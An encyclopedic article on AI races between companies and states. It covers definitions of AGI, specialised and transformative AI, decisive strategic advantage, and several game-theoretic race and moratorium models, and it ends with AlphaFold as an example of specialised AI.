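# Specialised AI and artificial general intelligence as triggers of an AI race

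## Two kinds of system that could start a race

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build or use a powerful artificial intelligence. People who study such races worry that developers in a hurry will neglect safety or break agreements with one another, and that the winner will keep the benefits. The strength of those pressures depends on the prize, which in turn depends on the kind of system the competitors think they can build.

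On 13 October 2017 fourteen people met in Tokyo to work on the problem of an AI race. GoodAI, a general AI research company in Prague, organised the workshop with the AI Roadmap Institute, which it had founded. In their account of the day, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, all of GoodAI, named two kinds of system that could set off a race. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as a system that can do a broad set of intellectual tasks "while continually improving itself". The other is specialised AI, also called narrow AI, which does one task or one family of tasks, however well it does them. It would have to be "sufficiently powerful" to start a race, but they gave no measure of that, so this kind is defined much more vaguely than AGI.

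They thought ordinary progress in narrow AI would raise competitive pressure and might damage cooperation, but was unlikely to give anyone a transformative advantage and so unlikely to start a "winner takes all" race. They left open whether AGI would arrive in the coming decades and whether any specialised AI would ever confer a large enough advantage, and thought it prudent not to rule out either.

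### Three routes and a guess about timing

The workshop drew a map of three directions that AI development might take, each with its own kind of race.

In the "transformative AGI" scenario, a general system changes society quickly and dramatically. The participants expected a winner-takes-all outcome, in which one actor has a monopoly on AGI and is years ahead of everyone else. They compared this to Britain in 1900, a country of 40 million people that had used a technological lead to build an empire with about a quarter of the world's land and population.

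The "Swiss Army knife" route also leads to general ability, but through a collection of narrow AIs, each expert in its own field. Different owners would control different AIs, so power would stay more balanced. The participants expected a "co-evolutionary" race here, with many actors at a similar level advancing in steps, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the early years of space exploration.

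On the narrow route, progress brings AGI no closer. Companies simply compete to have the most powerful system for each task.

None of the three routes has a specialised system setting off a winner-takes-all race, even though Rosa and colleagues had named specialised AI as a possible trigger. That possibility turns up only in their list of assumptions and counter-assumptions. The working assumption for 2017 was that companies were racing towards gradually better narrow AI, and for the people who could build it. For the future, the assumption was that at some point, "possibly 15 years" on, the world would enter a widely recognised winner-takes-all race for "recursive" AGI, meaning AGI that improves itself. That would put it around 2032. They offered no calculation for the figure, and beside it they listed three ways in which it might be wrong:

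- The race might still be an incremental one in 15 years, over narrow AI or over AGI that does not improve itself.
- There might be a limited winner-takes-all race for certain narrow capabilities, or for certain capabilities of a non-recursive AGI.
- A ceiling on the resources that support intelligence might stop any winner from running away with the prize.

A separate pair of assumptions concerned how quickly a system would improve itself. Self-improvement might proceed linearly or with diminishing returns, or it might accelerate past some threshold into an "intelligence explosion".

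In GoodAI's own analysis, fast self-improvement under one owner matters most to a race, and breadth matters less than the phrase "race to AGI" suggests. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), from an earlier workshop in the same series held in Prague in May 2017, called the first mover's advantage decisive because the system's capabilities would grow exponentially and others would struggle to catch up. GoodAI's later scenario exercise, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), adds that if self-improvement is slower than exponential, there may be time to bring even a dangerous AGI back under control. The Swiss Army knife is as broad as any AGI, yet the participants did not expect one winner to take everything.

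### What the word AGI runs together

In its core sense, AGI means AI that matches capable humans across most or all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Computer scientists adopted it after 2001, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, observe that people now often use it as shorthand for highly capable AI of various kinds. Researchers still dispute whether any existing system qualifies. The term complicates the analysis of races because it combines three properties: breadth, level of skill, and self-improvement.

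Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and then drew a grid that separates breadth from skill. The columns are for breadth, narrow or general. The rows are for skill, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is in the narrow column at the 99th percentile. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, is in the general column on the "emerging" row, because it could attempt almost any language task but did most of them no better than a beginner. ChatGPT is a general-purpose model, a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks. Such models are neither specialised AI nor, by most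 definitions, AGI.

Deep Blue is a clear example of skill alone. It could only play chess, and it took no part in designing a better chess computer.

Sorting systems into specialised and general is a coarse way to measure breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use a scale with several levels. They add that generality alone does not change a society. A technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

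The grid does not include self-improvement. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, but that is different from doing the research that produces a better AI. They mention recursive self-improvement only as something that some people speculate AGI might be capable of. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI and self-improving AI separately. It defines AGI as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. Its glossary defines "Recursive AI" as an AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research without human input and so create markedly more advanced systems. The glossary also has entries for an AI that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure and one that can engineer pandemic pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues write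 that some strategically relevant types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. If they are right, rivals could have a reason to race well before anyone builds an AGI.

Superintelligence is a level of ability beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name shaped much of the debate on AI races, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems tend to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. The paper therefore rejects the idea of a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence, since AI systems may never pass through a stage that looks human.

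Researchers disagree about whether specialised or general systems will prove stronger. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect specialisation to win. They argue that, with finite energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on one task can usually reach a higher level than one that must also cover unrelated tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that the early superhuman results, in chess, Go and protein structure prediction, came from single-task systems, but describes a clear trend towards flexible, general systems. That trend is real, but a lead in one field could still trigger a race, because rivals have the same reason to fear it whether a specialised or a general system provides it.

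### Defining AI by its effect

Another approach is to define a system by its effect on the world, whatever its design. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gives a more concrete definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time employment or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

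An AI system that only interprets surveillance data could process every camera feed and message that a state collects, a job for which no state could hire enough analysts. Someone watching only for AGI would miss this system because it lacks breadth. Morris and colleagues would classify it as narrow however well it performed, and it would fail on most of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. It may well meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, however. Karnofsky gives a leap in surveillance as an example of AI that could be transformative without being AGI, but cautions that whether it counted as transformative would depend on how events played out.

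Not everyone who uses the term "transformative AI" accepts that a narrow system could have so large an effect. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) adopt the term because it assumes little about a system's design, but they also list the ability to generalise across fields among the things AI must achieve before it can be transformative. This requirement is a forecast that may be correct, but it does not follow from the definition.

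"Transformative" also covers changes of very different sizes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts them into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has.

| Level | Change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
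| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The names can mislead, since Karnofsky's "transformative AI" matches the top level, not the middle one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place AI surveillance and drone swarms at the bottom level and think existing kinds of AI could be enough for them. They concede that someone might rank surveillance higher if it made authoritarian rule permanent. They think the top level could come from a single human-level intelligence or from many separate services that together do every task. The second option is close to the Tokyo workshop's Swiss Army knife.

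The bottom level is the most interesting for the study of races. Nuclear weapons had little effect on most economic activity, yet the two superpowers raced to build them. A system can therefore be worth racing for even if it is far too narrow to transform the economy, as long as it changes a domain that rivals cannot accept losing.

If a definition is based on a system's effects, nobody can be sure that the system meets it until those effects have happened. This is why Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level in terms of the *potential* for change. Competitors cannot wait that long, so they have to act on a forecast.

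### How large a lead, and for how long

In a winner-takes-all race, being first is worth far more than being second, and far more than whatever a competitor earns along the way. The most extreme prize is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the argument that a country must build powerful AI before its rivals do relies on an often unstated premise that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

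A decisive strategic advantage is hard to gain, and what it requires changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon in existence at the time, is at best a doubtful case, because nobody can settle whether it would have been enough. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and kept replenishing its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of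 its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated how powerful a single project with a billion-dollar budget could become. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

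The other measure of a lead is lead time, which is how long the first holder of a capability has it before rivals match it. For the atomic bomb it was about four years, from the American test of July 1945 to the Soviet one of August 1949. The capability gap that a given lead time produces depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader's system is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. A follower who is a year behind faces a twofold gap if the doubling time is a year, a sixteenfold gap if it is three months, and a gap of about 4,000 times if it is one month. Self-improvement matters so much to the argument because it can shorten the doubling time, which can make an ordinary capability gap enormous even if the lead time stays the same.

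The formula assumes that the follower stays a fixed distance behind the leader on the same path, but followers often narrow the gap. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the common view that gradual progress should leave nobody with a decisive advantage. On that view, followers will always narrow the gap because sudden jumps in technology are rare, no single project out-invents the rest of the world, and trade and theft spread what each project learns.

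Whether a particular system could start a winner-takes-all race, or only a milder one, comes down to four questions.

1. How broad is the system? The answer can lie anywhere between one task and the full range of intellectual work.

2. Does it speed up its own improvement? Getting better with more data is not enough. The AI has to do some of the research that produces better AI, so that progress feeds further progress.

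3. How large an advantage does it give, and how long does the advantage last? A huge lead that rivals can copy in a month may be worth less than a moderate one that holds for ten years. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) weigh a version of this question when they ask whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

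4. How do rivals respond? They may try to build the same thing, but they may also buy it, steal it, defend against it, negotiate over it or ignore it. Their response follows from what they believe about the system, so one that gives little real advantage can still start a race if rivals overrate it.

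## Race models: a prize for general intelligence and a prize in one field

No AI race has finished yet, so researchers study them using games. Each player, a company or a state, chooses how careful to be, and the rules determine what it gains or loses. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A number represents the value of the prize. Researchers explain in their introductions what kind of AI would be worth that much, but their equations often don't distinguish between kinds of AI.

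### Cutting safety to finish first

Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which the authors assume will be extremely powerful. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a ceiling µ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

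Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, since research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *e* times the safety level. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*),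 which falls to zero once µ reaches *en*.

When µ is high, skill decides the race and teams gain little by skimping on precautions. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Enmity also matters a great deal. With five teams and µ = 2, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 2 and maximum enmity:

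| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge increases the danger here because teams can tell when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. However, the ranking of the two informed cases varies, and open information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

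More teams usually mean more danger, but the risk can fall slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The reduction is small and limited to these conditions, so it is a poor argument for adding competitors.

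Nothing in these equations is specific to general intelligence, and Armstrong and colleagues say the model can apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage. The model leaves out any income earned along the way. It also doesn't represent the passage of time, because the teams choose once and the race is over.

### What a second prize does

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask who would enter the race at all. They think narrow AI poses no existential threat, and they reserve the winner-takes-all prize for AGI, whose inventor would hold a "potentially world-dominating technology".

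Naudé and Dimitri's model is an all-pay contest, in which losers do not get their money back. A team that spends *x* while its rival spends *y* wins with probability *ax*/(*h* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance that the team's technology allows and *h* is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of spending costs *k*. Each team wants the highest possible chance of winning but will not accept an expected loss, so it spends until the two teams' total spending reaches *a*/*k* − *h*, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient.

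In equilibrium, only the team with the highest coefficient spends anything. If a team has *a* = 0.4, *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 1, its coefficient is 3. Once it has spent 3, a rival with *a* = 0.35 would lose money on every unit it spent, so the rival stays out. Naudé and Dimitri infer that the number of teams competing for AGI will never be large, and in 2018 they counted perhaps half a dozen serious contenders. The result depends on the leader's motive, because a leader that maximises profit spends less, which can leave room for a weaker team.

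They then add an intermediate prize for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. If the prize is worth 0.2 and the team's best chance of winning it is 0.5, the extra expected income (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1) has the same effect as raising *a* from 0.4 to 0.5. Spending rises from 3 to 4, and the chance of reaching AGI rises from 30% to 32%.

A profitable specialised system could be such a prize, and would then help pay for the race to AGI. This holds only because Naudé and Dimitri assume that the same research leads to both prizes. If the specialised product needed separate research, it might draw money away from AGI instead.

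They recommend that governments offer intermediate prizes through public procurement, to raise the cost of entry and the quality of the research. They also propose a tax on the winner that rises with the unfriendliness of its AGI. They accept that a second prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. The benefit to quality is less convincing, because their model of the contest has no variable for safety and they simply assume that teams that spend more will build something better.

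### Supremacy in any field

In their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts repeated the Tokyo workshop's two triggers almost word for word and added AI made for espionage and cyberterrorism. They objected that the teams in Armstrong's model never adapt to one another during the race.

The model that followed, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, has a prize that fits either trigger. The prize is supremacy in some domain *X*, and *X* can be anything. The race has these ingredients:

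- *W* is the number of development rounds needed to reach supremacy.
- *b* is the income available in each round from intermediate products. The teams share it in proportion to their speed.
- *B* is the final prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. Teams that finish together share it.
- *s* is the speed of a team that ignores safety. A safe team has speed 1 and also pays a cost *c* in every round.
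- *p_r* is the probability that a team which always ignores safety suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

There is also a chance that someone catches an unsafe team in a given round, in which case it earns nothing in that round.

Each team always acts safely, never acts safely, or starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate 100 teams that meet in pairs and tend to imitate teams that are doing better. They record which behaviour spreads, rather than looking for the choice a perfectly rational player would make.

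The outcome depends on how the prize per round, *B*/*W*, compares with the income per round, *b*. With *B* = 10,000 and *b* = 4, the prize in a race of 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, 25 times the income. In a race of 1,000,000 rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round, 1/400 of the income, and teams can largely ignore it. The prize per round equals the income at 2,500 rounds.

#### The short race

These figures are for the race of 100 rounds, with *s* = 1.5 and *p_r* = 0.6, and ignore the small sums from income and safety costs. Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 per round each. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 150 per round, or 75 each. They keep it only 40% of the time, so each averages 30. An unsafe team facing a safe one always finishes first and averages 40% of 150, which is 60.

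| A team's average payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but if both cut corners, each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get if neither did.

Two thresholds generalise the example. Safety is better for the teams as a group when 1/2 exceeds (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2, which means when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Whether safety spreads by imitation is a separate matter. It depends on how each behaviour does on average against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, so it compares the sums of the two rows in the table. Safety comes out ahead only when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three zones:

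- Below 0.33, ignoring safety is what teams do, and it also gives them the highest average payoff.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, teams would be better off if all were safe, but they drift into unsafe work.
- Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that teams choose safety of their own accord.

The middle zone, where regulation helps, contains two kinds of problem. The payoffs imply that when *p_r* is above 0.67, a team does best to be safe if its rival is safe. Teams still drift into unsafe work up to 0.78, because being the only safe team is such a disadvantage. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a credible promise from the rival could be enough to prevent this, but below 0.67 a promise would not help without some penalty for breaking it.

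With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners and wins.

#### The long race

When the prize is remote, payoffs depend mainly on the steady income. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no monitoring, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each if they escape disaster. Speed no longer affects this comparison, because equally fast teams split the market evenly. Unsafe work therefore gives the higher average payoff as long as *p_r* is below 0.5. However, teams that copy their rival's caution can compete with unsafe teams once *p_r* passes 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, teams are more careful than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

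This case for taking risks is sound only for setbacks roughly as bad as a bankruptcy. The model defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the racing teams, and no team can lose more than its winnings. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt a team's competitors and found the short-race thresholds unchanged. But the model leaves out harm to the public, so a disaster that killed people outside the race would count as no worse than a bankruptcy.

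### Where breadth went

Han's model has no variable for how many tasks the winning system can do. An AGI worth 10,000 that is 100 rounds away has a prize of 100 per round. A specialised system worth 1,000 that is ten rounds away has the same prize per round, and with the same income and risks it produces the same race. An AGI a million rounds away produces the slow kind of race, however general it would be. Han and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about the two kinds of system, but it can be inferred from their equations. It favours the view of the Tokyo participants who thought a winner-takes-all race for a narrow capability was possible.

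Breadth could still affect the race indirectly, in either direction. A more general system may well carry a larger final prize, but it is also likely to need more rounds. A general-purpose model can also earn money from many kinds of customer before the race ends, which raises *b* and makes the race less intense.

Two other properties fit the model badly. AI that does AI research might shorten the rest of the race, but the model fixes *W* at the start. Lead time has no variable of its own, so it has to be included in *B*.

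Han and colleagues treat AGI as something a team can reach in one race, but they think this is too simple because AGI will need solutions to several subproblems, which may arrive on different time scales. If so, a "race to AGI" could contain a short race in one field and a long one in another, and the same regulator might need to restrain the short race but not the long one.

### When a state would rather stop

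Two games between states give more weight to the safety of the outcome. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has only a 25% chance, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, then accelerating alone gains a country 25 on average, but it also brings a risk that both countries bear.

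If that shared risk reduces each country's payoff by 10, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it reduces each payoff by 40, two outcomes are stable, one in which both accelerate and one in which both hold back. Both countries prefer the second, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back too.

Abraham and colleagues also wrote a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn something while they wait. With the gain at 25, the cost at 10 and a 50% chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country will hold back only if steady development earns it at least 15 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, an extra 1.7 is enough. This matches Han's long race, where a distant prize matters less than regular income.

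They define AGI for this purpose as a discontinuous change from existing AI that brings materially different payoffs. A specialised system that caused the same jump in payoffs would fit their equations just as well.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask directly when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Their prize is superintelligence. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. They based that figure on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables then settle the matter:

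- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. Its unit is the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a hated rival's victory.
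- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory.

Write *v* for the winner's advantage, *r* for the 15% risk, and *q* for the chance that the rival would win if both paused. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

*C* ≥ (*v*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*q* − 1.

A state whose rival races will pause anyway if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*v*/*r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

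In these two formulas e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Both thresholds come from setting the expected payoff of pausing equal to that of racing. For two evenly matched states they work out as follows:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
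| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach.

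Unequal states can end up in a fourth world, Subversion. This happens, for example, when the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, *C* is 2, and the other values are those in the top row. The frontrunner pauses because it has so much to lose from an accident, and the laggard races because it has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners. If *C* were 4, the laggard would pause too.

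In the formulas, when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize, but without the risk. This is a careful delay rather than the lasting ban that the word "moratorium" suggests, since neither state would win the prize under a lasting ban.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, analyses the lasting ban with simpler arithmetic. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains on average only if the chance of losing control is below win/(win + doom), where "win" is the value of winning and "doom" is the size of the loss from an uncontrolled AI. If doom is nine times as large as win, the limit is 10%. Above that limit, each side would rather not build if the other does not. The limit does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one.

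Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see a trust dilemma here. They argue that the usual reason for racing, a decisive military advantage for the winner, is equally a reason to expect war between the great powers during the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of games for RAND and again finds that adding existential risks could make cooperation possible.

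*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, the winner takes the whole prize and a catastrophe harms winner and loser alike, so the catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and only the fear of coming second remains. The results differ because the two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If the rival will build the system anyway and at the same risk, a state faces the same harm whether it races or stops. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses may still win, and win safely, so its restraint does reduce the danger. The better description depends on how close the two sides are and whether stopping would slow the other side down.

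Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, which received more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. Both are evidence of concern, but *C* is a ratio, so it may not have risen if governments have also come to expect more from winning. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

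### Would the winner get a decisive advantage?

The results of all these games depend heavily on the winner's advantage, which is assumed in every one of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a key issue whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Fear of this could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the assumption most closely, in *Against racing to AGI*. On their account, any AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage can be the target of a race, whether the advantage comes from general or specific capabilities.

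They doubt that the winner would get one, for three reasons.

AI progress may be fairly continuous, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that dominates everything below it. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have no decisive edge over rivals at level 29. Large gaps are hard to open if each advance costs more than the last, while followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast even a very capable AI could build them.

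**Theft.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival state that steals the trained model immediately closes much of the gap with the leader, if it has the skill to run and improve the model.

A state that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong incentive to attack first, through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The threat alone might hold back the state that is ahead.

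The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone can react. This answers the point about small gaps. It also weakens the point about theft, because a stolen model is only as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft. If capability doubles every month and the thief cannot keep up that pace, the leader's model will be eight times as capable as the one stolen three months earlier. The reply is weaker against the point about sabotage, since faster research does not make a data centre less vulnerable to a missile, though the attacker would have less time to notice and decide.

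Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have any advantage. This lowers the expected value of winning, as their case against racing requires. But it does not show that a winner who kept control would fail to dominate, so a government that trusted its engineers to keep control could accept the answer and still race.

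Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The added risks of a race then reduce the 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the 4 to 3. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But against a rival that races, racing still yields 1 instead of 0, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. They ask readers to look at the order of the outcomes, not the exact values, and rest the remainder of their case on cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, as ways to keep the rival from racing.

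The objections apply differently to a specialised system. It is unlikely to bring world domination, but if it defeated a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to fear it even if the leader were not fifteen levels ahead in general capability.

A race may not need a decisive prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no finishing line. A side that slows down to improve safety immediately becomes less secure if the other carries on, so both keep safety near the minimum. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this a race, because they think a race needs a defined goal, and without a decisive advantage the losers can catch up later. They are right that the stakes are lower, but the pressure to skimp on safety remains, and a series of leads in single fields could sustain it.

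### What the models can show without data

Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get. Nobody has estimated the parameters of any of these games from a real race, but the games can still show whether a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. In some consistent games, rational, selfish states stop racing, so it is not true in general that states will always race. Even great danger does not guarantee that they will stop if neither side's restraint affects that danger.

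The models cannot be used to tell which game the world is in. Han's middle zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78 only because *s* is set to 1.5, which is an illustrative value and not a measured one. If ignoring safety made a team just 10% faster, the zone would run from 0.09 to 0.70. If it made a team three times as fast, the zone would run from 0.67 to 0.89. A disaster probability of 0.5 falls inside the zone in the first case but below it in the second, where the model implies that unsafe teams should be left alone.

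Companies can report what they earn from AI now, which gives a rough idea of *b*, and they could in principle record how much time their safety work takes. The final prize is harder to measure because no one has won it and competitors may not agree on what it is worth. In most of the models, all players have the same correct view of the stakes. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about how bad losing control would be among the things they left out.

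## AlphaFold and genome-design models: specialised AI in biology

Builders of specialised AI have already competed to predict protein structures, in a contest with dates, scores and a clear winner, so biology offers some of the evidence that the games lack. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Determining one structure experimentally can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the structures of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of known sequences.

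### What AlphaFold 2 does

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It works in four steps:

1. Software searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two positions in the chain have tended to mutate together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.
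2. A neural network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and so works out which parts of the chain lie close together.
3. A second part of the network gives each amino acid a position and an orientation in space.
4. The network takes its own answer as a new input and repeats the process to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is. It does nothing else, so it cannot read a paper or plan an experiment. Morris and colleagues classify it as "superhuman" narrow AI, the highest level in their grid.

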